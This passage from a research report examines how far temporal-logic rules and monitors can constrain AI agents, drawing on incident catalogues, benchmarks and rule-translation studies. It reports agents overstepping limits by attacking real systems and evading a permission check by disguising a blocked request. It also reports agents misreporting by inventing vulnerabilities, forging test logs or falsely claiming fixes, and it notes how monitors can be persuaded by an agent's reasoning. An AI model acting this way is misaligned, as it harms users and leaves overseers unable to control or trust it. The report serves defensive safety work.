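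The system card describes another fabrication that a rule can handle. When asked to find vulnerabilities in software, earlier versions of Mythos Preview occasionally inserted some and reported them as existing flaws. The owner can require a script that reproduces the flaw on an untouched copy of the software before accepting the report. Security engineers have good reason to require this anyway, and the check doesn't depend on why the agent cheated.

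### If a monitor blocked every harmful act

These examples suggest an objection: if a monitor blocks every harmful act, nobody needs to know what the agent intended. Four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026 support it. Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error connected them to real systems, and they attacked some of these. Three of the models explained themselves differently:

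- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published a malicious software package.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model decided that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised that it wasn't.

A single rule against contacting anything outside the exercise network would have blocked all of these attacks. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope, but the rule was easy to derive from their statement that there was no internet access.

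The objection holds wherever the owner can list the harmful acts completely. A complete list is harder to write when the agent is trying to get around it, because the agent will look for gaps that a careless agent would reach only if its work happened to lead there. In one incident with Mythos Preview, a check stopped the agent from starting a process with extra permissions. The agent acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again, and another check caught it.

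An owner can list the permitted acts and have the monitor refuse everything else, including acts nobody thought of, but this doesn't stop an agent that can do harm using only the acts its job requires. It works well for an agent with a narrow job, such as handling returns. A coding agent, however, has to be able to edit source files and write to its user, and with those two permissions it can insert a backdoor and send a false report. Agent B did harm by leaving something out, which a monitor can't prevent because it can't block a call that never happens.

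A monitor can use repeated attempts as a proxy for an agent's determination. It can count the calls it has refused and pause the run after, say, the third so that a person can review it. Some of these pauses will have innocent causes that somebody would need to fix anyway. Anthropic found that agents most often tried to get around restrictions when they lacked access that the task required or when something was broken.

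### Agents that acted despite a warning

Wang and colleagues studied why agents did harm in 208 sessions. They cut each session off just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with the context unchanged and five times with each single edit to it. One edit added a warning, naming the hazard and its consequence, to the latest tool output. In 42 of the 208 sessions (20%), the model repeated the harm at least four times out of five, and no edit halved the rate. They label these sessions "Saw the hazard, acted anyway". DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 22 of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 15, and GPT-5.6-luna none.

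The experiment shows that the warning was in the model's input and did not change what the model did. It doesn't establish the intent that the label suggests, because a model that understood the danger and disregarded it would behave the same way as one that failed to connect the warning with its next command. The harmful step also served the user's task, so there is no sign of a competing goal.

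The agents' own words don't establish what they intended either. GPT-5.6-sol read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool output had shown the hazard before the agent acted, but the agent's text didn't name the hazard beforehand in any of the 164. Gemini's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. That could be concealment, but an agent that never noticed the harm would also leave it out.

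The 42 sessions matter to a rule writer regardless of the agent's motive. Telling the agent about the danger fails in these cases, so a monitor that blocks the step is most useful there.

Anthropic's investigation shows how much work it takes to learn more about a model's motive. The company first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said. By then, its researchers had rerun the models from points within the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behaviour when there were clearer signs that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The two models therefore differed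 in what would have stopped them, which no single trace could have shown.

METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to have this kind of access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data.

The evidence that agents knew what they were doing is stronger for the Hugging Face attack than for the 42 sessions, because some agents in the attack wrote that it was out of scope and joined it anyway. A statement that counts against the agent is more convincing than one that excuses it, such as Mythos 5's remarks about a simulation.

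### Letting a model judge the propositions

Code can't evaluate whether a claim is unsupported, but another language model can estimate it. The owner keeps the formula, for instance G(reply → not unsupported), and uses the model to judge whether "unsupported" is true at each reply. The rest of the monitor works as before.

This approach can cover many of the failures above. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents that use tools, compares an agent's report with the time-ordered evidence from its tools and separates misleading reports from honest accounts of failure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies a similar approach to real coding sessions. It uses a language model with a written rubric to judge whether a session contains a given kind of misbehaviour and to mark whether that judgement was a "tough call".

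With a judge, the same trace may get different verdicts, because the judge's answers can change from one day to another or after an update. Storing each answer in the trace helps a little, because anyone can then recompute the formula's verdict from the stored answers, but they can't be sure that the answers were right.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of steps the judge checks. If a judge wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of harmless steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over 200 such steps is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the judge examines only the final report, the chance is 1%. An owner should therefore use a model-judged proposition at a few important steps and check the rest with code.

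A more serious weakness is that the agent can influence the judge. Ordinary code has many faults, but an agent's reasoning can't persuade it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents in the test but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing was real. METR had a related problem at OpenAI, where the GPT-5.6 Sol agents helping with the analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

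A judge that saw only an agent's tool calls and their results, without its reasoning, would be harder to persuade. But it would miss the agent that made its estimate less accurate on purpose, because only the reasoning revealed the intent. Using two judges, one with the reasoning and one without, would cover more cases but raise more false alarms.

It is better to ask the model a narrower question where possible. If an agent writes "all tests pass", the model only has to recognise a claim about the tests, and code can then check the claim against the latest test run in the trace. The model can still misread the sentence, but it no longer decides whether the claim is true. For claims that no record can settle, such as "the report covers the main risks", the owner can let the model give "tough call" as a third answer and have a person decide before the reply goes out.

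## What incident catalogues suggest about the share within reach

The cases so far show which kinds of failure a rule can capture, but not how common each kind is. Catalogues of reported incidents are the best available evidence of how common they are. None records whether a temporal rule would have applied, so an estimate has to start from the causes they do record and work out what a rule against each cause would need.

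### From 253 reports to 199 incidents

Wang and colleagues built the most suitable catalogue, because it gives each incident a single root cause. They used AI agents to search the web in six rounds for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and found 253. Another agent compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem or a security advisory. It confirmed 168 records unchanged and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records contradicted their sources and seven remained unconfirmed, which leaves 244.

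From these, they kept the incidents in which the agent chose the action that caused the harm. This excludes failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases where an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. They also left out incidents that nobody could recreate without training a model. The remaining 199 include attacks that researchers only demonstrated and incidents from companies' own evaluations.

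Two language models from different companies labelled each incident independently, using a written guide, and a third model settled their disagreements on 134 incidents. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.65 and 0.88 for the first two models, depending on the type of label. One author later read 30 random incidents and agreed with the root cause in all of them, but agreeing with a label is easier than choosing one. When the third model relabelled 72 incidents without access to the earlier labels, it picked the same root cause in only 55 (76%).

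Some disagreement is unavoidable because many incidents have several causes. The guide's rule is to classify each incident by the cause closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear.

### Matching causes to rules

The table lists the nine causes. The last column is this report's own judgement, based on the cases in the previous sections.

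| Root cause | Incidents | The agent's action did harm because … | What a rule would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 82 | it followed instructions in outside text | provenance labels |
| Unchecked authority | 27 | it took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that people would require | calls and their order |
| Goal overreach | 27 | it left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox | only proxies exist |
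| Wrong target | 25 | it acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | facts about the target |
| Untrusted component | 21 | a tool or package was malicious or changed after its approval | facts about the component, or provenance labels |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | it broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | calls and their order |
| Fabrication | 6 | it stated false facts and someone relied on them | no usable rule |
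| Failure escalation | 2 | its attempt to recover from an error made things worse | only proxies exist |
| Manipulation | 1 | somebody persuaded or pressured it in conversation | no usable rule |

Unchecked authority translates almost directly into rules, because by definition a confirmation or limit was missing, and a rule can require one. For failure escalation, a proxy rule could ban destructive commands after a failed call, though it would also block some legitimate repairs. In one example of fabrication, Cursor's support bot reportedly invented a login policy, which led customers to cancel their subscriptions. The harm came from the content of a sentence, and code can't distinguish an invented policy from a real one without a complete list of the company's policies.

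Adding up the causes gives this report's estimate of the share within reach, first for all 199 incidents and then for the 72 that harmed someone outside a test or demonstration.

| What a rule would need | All 199 incidents | 72 with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and their order | 35 (18%) | 28 (39%) |
| Also facts about the target or component, or provenance labels | 128 (64%) | 25 (35%) |
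| Only proxies exist | 29 (15%) | 10 (14%) |
| No usable rule | 7 (4%) | – |
| Not assigned | – | 9 (13%) |

The estimate assigns a whole class of incidents to a row if a typical incident in that class fits the row. The figures are therefore upper limits on the share of incidents that could be written as rules. They don't measure how many incidents would be prevented, because to prevent an incident, a rule would also have to pass the tests for observation, timing and foresight. At DataTalks.Club, even a working approval rule would probably not have helped, because the owner agreed with the deletion.

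### Why real harm looks different

Rules that need only the calls and their order could cover 39% of the 72 incidents with real-world harm but 18% of all 199 in the catalogue, mainly because of prompt injections. The catalogue includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, and 76 of those are prompt injections. Researchers look for these flaws and often publish them before anyone has exploited them. Only 2 of the incidents with real-world harm were prompt injections, while 23 involved a wrong target and 21 involved unchecked authority.

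This also changes which facts a monitor needs. In the whole catalogue, most incidents in the second row require provenance labels, which are hard to track through a language model. Among the 72, nearly all second-row incidents require facts about a target, such as which database a command will reach. A monitor can often look these facts up.

The nine incidents are unassigned because Wang and colleagues don't give separate counts for their causes within the 72. Ten of the 72 had an attacker, and only two of those were prompt injections, so several of the nine probably involved malicious tools or packages, which would belong in the second row.

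The overall mix is also shifting towards accidents. In 2025, 13 of the incidents had no attacker and 50 had one. Between January and October 2026, 77 had no attacker and 59 had one. An owner worried mainly about losing a database should therefore give more weight to the figures for real-world harm, but one whose agent reads email from strangers shouldn't ignore the demonstrated attacks, because criminals can copy them.

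### Single cases and a range

An incident doesn't always need the kind of rule its class suggests. The next table compares the suggested and needed kinds of rule for eight incidents, using Wang and colleagues' definitions of the causes.

| Incident | Root cause | What the class suggests | What a rule would actually need |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deletes emails | instruction disregard | calls and their order | the calls and the user's messages |
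| Replit wipes a database during a freeze | instruction disregard | calls and their order | the database that the tests use |
| Coding agents push internal screenshots to public repositories | unchecked authority | calls and their order | whether the repository is public |
| DataTalks.Club loses its course platform | wrong target | facts about the target | Terraform's list of targets |
| EchoLeak | untrusted instruction | provenance labels | the text of the reply |
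| A mail tool adds a hidden recipient | untrusted component | facts about the component | a monitor after the tool |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | goal overreach | only a proxy | a list of permitted hosts |
| A support bot invents a login policy | fabrication | no usable rule | no usable rule |

Rules for the Replit and screenshot incidents need more information than the calls provide, so 18% and 39% are probably too high for rules that use only the calls. An owner could require approval for every push to a repository, but coding agents push so often that people would soon approve without looking. A rule for the Hugging Face attack needs less than the attack's class suggests, because a plain rule about hosts covers it.

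Labels can also depend on the labeller's judgment. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes the agent in the PocketOS accident as ignoring an instruction, which would make the label "instruction disregard". Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which points to "wrong target". The missing confirmation step points to "unchecked authority". All three labels fall in the top two rows of the estimate, so the choice would not affect the combined total of those rows.

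That total is 163 of the 199 incidents (82%), or 53 of the 72 with real-world harm (74%). Different assumptions would change both figures:

- *All incidents, low.* When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, about 29% of the successful ones got past a provenance rule. The same share of the 82 untrusted instructions would be 24 incidents. Suppose also that no rule could catch any of the 21 untrusted components, which is deliberately pessimistic. That leaves 118 incidents (59%).
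- *All incidents, high.* Of the 27 cases of goal overreach, 21 happened in vendors' evaluations, where a rule about permitted hosts or files may be enough. Counting all 21 gives 184 incidents (92%).
- *Real-world harm, low.* Prompt injection hardly matters here, so the labels are the larger uncertainty. The second labelling changed the root cause of 17 incidents. If all 17 left the top two rows, 36 would remain (50%).
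- *Real-world harm, high.* Counting the 10 cases of goal overreach gives 63 incidents (88%).

The range is therefore about 59% to 92% for the whole catalogue and 50% to 88% for real-world harm. These are rough limits, not statistical intervals. The 50% figure is probably too low, because many of the 17 changes would move an incident between the top two rows rather than out of them.

### The Agent Incident Registry

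*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 candidate records from 17 types of source and merged duplicates, leaving 487. Each record must have a source with a supporting quotation. The registry classifies mechanisms differently from Wang and colleagues' catalogue, so the estimate by cause can't be repeated on its records, but the two catalogues can be compared on how much real harm involved an attacker.

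The closest match to Wang and colleagues' 72 incidents is a group of 81 records in which a generative AI system acted and someone suffered real harm. Of these 81, 34 (42%) were failures with no attacker and 44 were attacks observed in the wild. By comparison, 62 of Wang and colleagues' 72 incidents (86%) had no attacker.

Part of this gap comes from what each catalogue includes. The Registry goes back to 2022 and covers misuse. Wang and colleagues leave out agents with a malicious owner and count attack campaigns from threat reports separately. If the Registry's mix is closer to what owners face, 74% is probably too high for real-world harm, because rules do poorly against a user who misuses an agent through ordinary calls.

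The whole Registry has 92 failures without an adversary, 87 of which involved real harm. Not all of them are evidence about language-model agents, because the Registry also includes robots and other physical systems.

Kumar and colleagues warn against reading any of their counts as failure rates, and their own checks found that the share of records involving real harm depends on which sources are included. That share is 24% among the 336 records in which a generative system acted. It rises to 31% without a single research website, which supplied 75 of those records, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Their second reviewer could see the first one's labels, so they report no measure of agreement. They disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

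### Everyday failures of coding tools

News stories and security reports favour dramatic incidents. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studies more ordinary failures, drawn from 16,586 issues that users posted on GitHub about coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures that involved no attacker. An issue can have several labels, so the shares below don't add up to 100%.

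| Type of failure | Issues | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint or instruction | 221 | 40% |
| Destructive operations | 134 | 24% |
| Getting around access controls | 100 | 18% |
| Forgetting earlier context | 89 | 16% |
| Claiming work without evidence of having done it | 86 | 16% |
| Forging evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 10% |

Broken instructions are far more common here than in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, where they are the root cause of 6 of the 67 incidents with coding agents (9%). Some of the difference arises because incidents here can have more than one label. An agent that deletes the wrong folder against instructions gets both labels here but only "wrong target" there. Users may also be more likely to complain when an agent ignored something they had said. Still, the user had already stated a rule in 221 cases, which is encouraging for the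 test that someone could have written the rule beforehand. The count doesn't show how many of those instructions code could check.

One of the issues shows how far such a rule gets. A developer told an agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." A direct translation is

G(edit → not changes_existing_line)

and a monitor can evaluate the proposition by comparing the file before and after the edit. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, so the system failed to start, and it then falsely claimed to have undone the change. If it altered an existing line, the monitor would have blocked the edit. The agent also added a new library that didn't work in the production environment, and this crashed the live system. That edit satisfies the formula, because it only added code. Catching it requires another rule, such as G(deploy → O tested_in_copy), where the copy matches the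 production environment.

False reports are also more common among the GitHub issues. Between 86 and 139 of the 547 issues (16% to 25%) involve an unsupported claim or forged evidence, depending on how much the two labels overlap. Fabrication accounts for only 3% of Wang and colleagues' catalogue, but that catalogue includes only incidents with a harmful action and gives each one cause, so it mostly misses false reports that accompany another failure. The 4% with no usable rule therefore understates how often an agent does something that rules can't judge. Al Hasan and Biswas call such claims "deception" but add that they are describing outputs, not the model's intent.

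### Incidents that nobody reports

An incident enters a catalogue only if somebody notices it and writes about it. This distorts the estimate in two directions.

When a rule blocks a harmful action, such as a deletion, the attempt is rarely reported. Incident catalogues therefore mostly omit easily preventable failures where such rules are already in use. Temporal logic rules could probably prevent a larger share of all harmful attempts than of reported incidents.

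Catalogues also leave out failures that nobody has noticed. In one issue that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, an agent set up an oversized cloud database at $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400. A price limit would have caught this, but failures that no rule covers, such as a subtle backdoor or a deliberately inaccurate answer, can also go unnoticed and may never be found. The share of failures that rules can't catch is therefore probably larger than the catalogues suggest. Nobody knows which of the two distortions is larger.

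Companies also differ in how much they publish. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of Wang and colleagues' incidents, OpenAI's in 50, and Google's in 22. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to the number of users and the companies' openness. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI include incidents from those companies' own evaluations.

The lack of logs is a bigger problem for a rule writer. Anyone with the trace of a failed run could evaluate a formula on it and on ordinary runs of the same task, but public reports rarely make this possible. Wang and colleagues found that the reports seldom include the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output before the harmful step. For 390 of 487 records, the Registry's sources don't show whether a safeguard held. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that incident databases depend on voluntary,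 mostly public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. It recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools for investigators.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving agents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that the logs must include tool calls or changes to an agent's memory. Recent amendments postpone the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

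### A deletion without an agent

Incidents are sometimes blamed on an agent that wasn't involved. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised a story in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said a production company had let an AI agent into a server, where it deleted a fully edited season of the reality show The Challenge. The broadcaster TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation later found human error and no AI involvement. A backup had also failed, so the season had to be edited again from the raw footage, and the premiere moved to 2027.

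TV4's account is more convincing than the first story because it rests on an investigation rather than unnamed sources. Wang and colleagues' verification also flagged the case as contradicting its sources, so it isn't among the 199. If it had stayed in, it would probably have counted as a wrong target or unchecked authority and raised the share within reach. A monitor on an agent's tool calls would have done nothing, since no agent was involved. A server rule against deleting the only copy of a file would have applied to people as well.

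Another case in the catalogue is disputed. According to press reports, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused an outage at the company's cloud service by deleting and recreating an environment, but Amazon blames misconfigured access controls. News reports are the only source for 29 of the 199 incidents, so a few more might turn out to be human mistakes.

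## How many written policies can be turned into checkable rules

A written policy states what an owner wants from an agent before anything goes wrong. Counting the requirements that code can check therefore gives a second measure, alongside incident catalogues, of what rules can capture. In three policies for agents with narrow jobs, code can enforce about three quarters of the requirements. For agents with broad access to a computer, researchers have written almost no policies precise enough for such a count.

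### Benchmarks without rules

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security or safety and recorded the rules stated in each. They distinguish general-purpose agents, which have broad tools such as a shell or a browser, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed job and only the tools for it.

| What the benchmark states | General-purpose | Domain-specific | All |
|---|---|---|---|
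| Nothing about safety or security | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Goals with undefined terms, such as "unsafe" | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Checkable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Checkable rules for everything the agent does | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 25 | 80 |

The top two rows make up 85% of the benchmarks. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent should refuse to forge a passport, but nothing in its instructions puts safety above the user's request. CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant for cars, has a checkable rule that the agent must list the details of an action and get the user's explicit yes before calling any tool whose description starts with "REQUIRES_CONFIRMATION".

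Unstated rules are a problem because benchmark designers disagree about what is obvious. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the missing policies of 20 domain-specific benchmarks from their tasks, but gave up, partly because the tasks often conflicted. In CRMArenaPro, a benchmark with a sales database, one task requires the agent to refuse, for privacy reasons, to say whether a "lead" (a potential customer) is qualified, but another requires it to answer nearly the same question. No sensible rule separates the two cases, so this requirement fails the first of the four tests.

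Checkable rules are possible for general-purpose agents, despite the zero result. Lemkin's code freeze and Yue's instruction to wait were both rules for agents with broad access, but the first covered only one project and the second only one inbox. A rule for everything a coding agent does has to fit both jobs that require deleting a database and jobs in which deleting one would be a disaster. Benchmarks also reflect what interests researchers, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, and companies may have more precise policies that they don't publish.

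### Three policies, requirement by requirement

Four of the five benchmarks with agent-wide rules are about customer service. Hong and colleagues analysed the most widely used of these, τ²-Bench, together with CAR-bench. They added MedAgentBench, in which an agent works with patient records. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so they had GPT-5.2 write 50 rules and took 38 more from an automated analysis of possible hazards.

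They set aside sentences that only give information, concern something the agent can't control, or don't fit the available tools. They then judged whether any of six kinds of check in program code could enforce each remaining requirement.

| Policy | Candidates | In scope | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench (voice assistant in a car) | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
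| MedAgentBench (patient records) | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The medical policy lowers the overall percentage. Without it, code could enforce 59 of 69 requirements (86%). The medical policy is also the weakest evidence of the three policies, because a language model wrote it and no hospital has used it.

The 74% of requirements counted as "enforceable" includes some that have no written check. Hong and colleagues lacked the expert knowledge needed for 10 of the 34 medical requirements, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Leaving those 10 out gives 83 of 126 (66%). A pharmacist could supply the missing information, so 74% is still a fair figure for what code could enforce with expert help.

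Hong and colleagues consider their rate a lower bound because they may have overlooked some kinds of check. For agents in general, the rate is more likely too high, because all three agents have a short list of tools and a well-organised database or set of controls, which make rules unusually easy to write. Claude Code and OpenClaw, which caused two of the accidents described earlier, are general-purpose agents with neither advantage.

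### Needing temporal logic and being expressible in it

Hong and colleagues count only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements (5%), all of them medical, as needing temporal logic or information-flow tracking. This count understates how many requirements can be written as temporal formulas, because it includes a requirement only if no simpler kind of check is enough, and most of the simpler checks are temporal formulas too. The table gives their example of each kind of check for an airline agent, translated into the notation used so far.

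| Kind of check | Example | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Only a ticket's owner can cancel it. | G(cancel(u, t) → owner(t) = u) |
| Schema constraint | Every output is a valid tool call or a message. | G(valid_call or message) |
| User confirmation | The program itself asks the user before a cancellation. | G(cancel → Y((not cancel) S confirm)) |
| Response template | A fixed summary follows each cancellation. | G(cancel → X fixed_summary) |
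| Temporal logic | No other tool works until the user has authenticated. | G(other_tool → O authenticate) |
| Information flow | The agent never receives other passengers' data. | G(result → not about_others), with provenance labels |

API validation, which checks one call against its arguments and the database, is enough for 61 of the 93 requirements. Each of these checks is an "always" formula with no other temporal operator, like the spending limit for Lobstar Wilde's wallet. Another 27 also need a schema constraint, a confirmation or a response template. "Confirm before acting" is an ordering rule, with the same form as the approval rule for deletions. Hong and colleagues can list it separately because a program can open a dialog box when the call is made and wait for a click, without having to keep a record of an earlier approval.

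Few requirements therefore need temporal logic, but nearly all of the 93 can be written in it if the monitor can look up the same facts the code uses.

The same requirement can even count as either kind, depending on what the monitor has access to. Hong and colleagues' medical server queries the database before each new entry to make sure that the patient exists. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, worked with recordings from the same benchmark and had no database to query. They required instead that the patient had already come up earlier in the run:

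G(write(p) → O retrieved(p)), for every patient p.

A database query can often replace a rule about the past in this way, because databases store the results of past events. The replacement can be weaker, though. To check who owns a ticket, Hong and colleagues added the user's number to the arguments of the cancellation tool, and the agent fills it in. An agent that has looked up the ticket could enter the owner's number while talking to somebody else. A rule with memory closes this gap:

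G(cancel(u, t) → (owner(t) = u and O authenticated(u)))

For the 61 single-call checks, a few lines of code inside the tool are usually best, because they apply to every caller and need no separate monitor. Many benchmarks lack such code. For example, the airline agent in τ²-Bench can cancel a flight that the customer has already taken, because the rule against it appears only in the prompt. Temporal formulas are most useful where no database records the relevant history, such as whether Yue had given a go-ahead or whether the tests had passed since the last edit. Such records are probably missing more often for agents that work through a shell, so the 5% may understate how often those agents need temporal logic.

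### What code could not check

Hong and colleagues sort the requirements that code can't enforce into four kinds. All of them can be written as formulas.

| Kind | Example | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and style | A medical assistant stays neutral. | G(reply → neutral) |
| No hallucination | The agent gives only information from the user or the tools. | G(reply → supported) |
| Following a procedure | The agent gets the user's details before the trip details. | G(ask_trip → O have_user_details) |
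| Common sense | The agent offers compensation only if the user explicitly asks. | G(offer → O asked) |

All four kinds fail the observation test because each formula contains a proposition about what a piece of text means. Timing isn't the obstacle, since a monitor could check each reply before releasing it.

Procedures are on this list even though temporal logic exists to state order. In the airline example, the order is easy to state, but the steps are hard to observe because they take place in conversation. A customer may give all the details in the first message, or the agent may ask two questions at once. An owner can instead write a rule for the order of the tool calls, G(get_flight_info → O get_user_info), without constraining the conversation. Hong and colleagues suggest a more thorough change, in which one sub-agent collects the user's details and another handles the trip once the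 first has finished.

The compensation rule can also fail the first test. If a customer writes, "This is my third delay this month. What can you do for me?", some people would call this an explicit request and others wouldn't, so they would disagree about which runs are acceptable. Hong and colleagues propose a precise substitute that blocks the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that, but few customers would send such a message unprompted. If the agent told them to, it would be offering compensation, which the original rule forbids. A button labelled "request compensation" would work better.

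### From English to formulas

Even when code can check a requirement, someone has to write it as a temporal logic formula. Few owners know how, so they would like a language model to do it. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the main bottleneck, because a monitor with a wrong formula gives false assurance. They cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were correct.

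Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well language models translate descriptions of toy problems, such as stacking blocks or painting tiles, into a language that planning programs can read. A program checked whether each translation described the same problem as a correct version. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, after extra training on the task.

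These numbers are weak evidence about agent policies today. A planning problem specifies a starting state and a goal, while a policy restricts what happens in between. The models are also old, and many of their errors came from adding object types that the problems didn't use. The large gap between valid and correct output still matters, because a syntax check would have passed almost all of the wrong translations.

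Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) ran a closer test in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. They had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, then checked all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first try 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) reports a similar 86% for a related logic, which describes what groups of agents can bring about. Newer models may do better, and 15 requirements are a small sample. But at 83%, about 7 of the 42 enforceable rules in τ²-Bench would be mistranslated, and someone would have to find the errors.

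Generating several candidate formulas helps only if someone can pick the correct one. With five tries per requirement, the best models produced at least one correct formula for 93% of them, but Newcomb and Ochoa point out that picking the correct one takes some knowledge of temporal logic.

The hardest requirement, with 17% correct on the first try, was short. It allows a manual override except under two named conditions. A typical wrong answer stated that if neither condition holds, the override is permitted at the next step. This restricts nothing while one of the conditions does hold, because an "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. The same mistake in an agent policy that allows refunds except during a freeze would look like this:

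- *Wrong*: G((not freeze) → refund_allowed)
- *Right*: G(refund → not freeze)

A refund during a freeze satisfies the wrong formula. The word "unless" causes similar trouble. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested models on 112 aerospace requirements and reports a case where GPT-4o read "unless" as a simple "not" when the word meant "until a condition occurs". Such exceptions are common in agent policies, and the compensation rule above contains one.

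### A generated rule that opens the wrong record

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the agent policy for τ-bench's retail store into rules. Their system, Agent-C, checks an agent's tool calls against rules such as "before this call, that call must have succeeded". The prompt included a complete rule for one tool and a list of facts that the rules could look up, so the model did not have to invent its own propositions.

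With the generated rules, an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B obeyed the policy in all the ordinary retail tasks and completed 42.11% of them. Hand-written rules gave identical results. Kamath and colleagues consider both sets of rules correct and conclude that models can translate such policies effectively.

The example they print suggests otherwise. It concerns the tool that opens a customer's record. In simplified form, the two rules are:

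- *Hand-written*: G(open_record(u) → O authenticated(u))
- *Generated*: G(open_record(u) → O authenticated)

The hand-written rule requires the record to belong to the customer the agent identified, while the generated rule requires only that the agent has identified some customer.

| Step | Call | Hand-written rule | Generated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | identify Ana by her email address | – | – |
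| 2 | open Ana's record | allowed | allowed |
| 3 | open Ben's record | blocked | allowed |

Under the generated rule, anyone with an account could ask for another customer's address and order history, and only the model's judgement could prevent the disclosure. The test was unlikely to reveal this, because customers in the ordinary tasks rarely have a reason to ask for someone else's record. Kamath and colleagues also built 17 adversarial retail tasks, some involving other people's orders, but they report results for the generated rules only on the ordinary tasks.

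The generated rule has another flaw, similar to the override mistake. It uses "or" to join six clauses that each require a customer lookup before a particular action, such as a cancellation or an exchange. A clause is true in any run that doesn't include its action, so a run that cancels an order without the lookup still satisfies the group if it makes no exchange. The six clauses therefore add almost no protection. This may do no harm in practice, since Kamath and colleagues say that the rules for other tools cover these extra checks.

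An owner can catch such errors without reading the formulas. For each rule, the owner writes one short run that the monitor should block and one that it should allow, then tests the monitor on both. Testing it on the three steps in the table would have exposed the missing check.

### An 88-rule medical policy in Cedar

Mondl and colleagues attempted the largest translation, converting the medical policy that Hong and colleagues had compiled into Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may do what. Hong and colleagues had programmed checks for 23 of the 88 rules by hand, and Mondl and colleagues wanted to cover more of them automatically.

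Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Cedar rules. A conventional program then checked them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that had no effect, and another language model judged whether they matched the policy's meaning. To make the comparison fair, Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe restrictions that were in Hong and colleagues' code but not in the policy text.

Cedar judges each request separately and has no memory. A second program therefore reads the run so far and sets flags, such as "the last patient search returned several people", which the Cedar rules can refer to. At least seven rules depend on earlier steps in this way. One blocks every other call until the agent has narrowed a search down to one patient:

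G(other_call → not ((not one_match) S several_matches))

In Cedar, the temporal part of this rule is in the code that sets the flag, and Cedar's own checks can't find mistakes in that code. Mondl and colleagues suggest temporal logic for future work.

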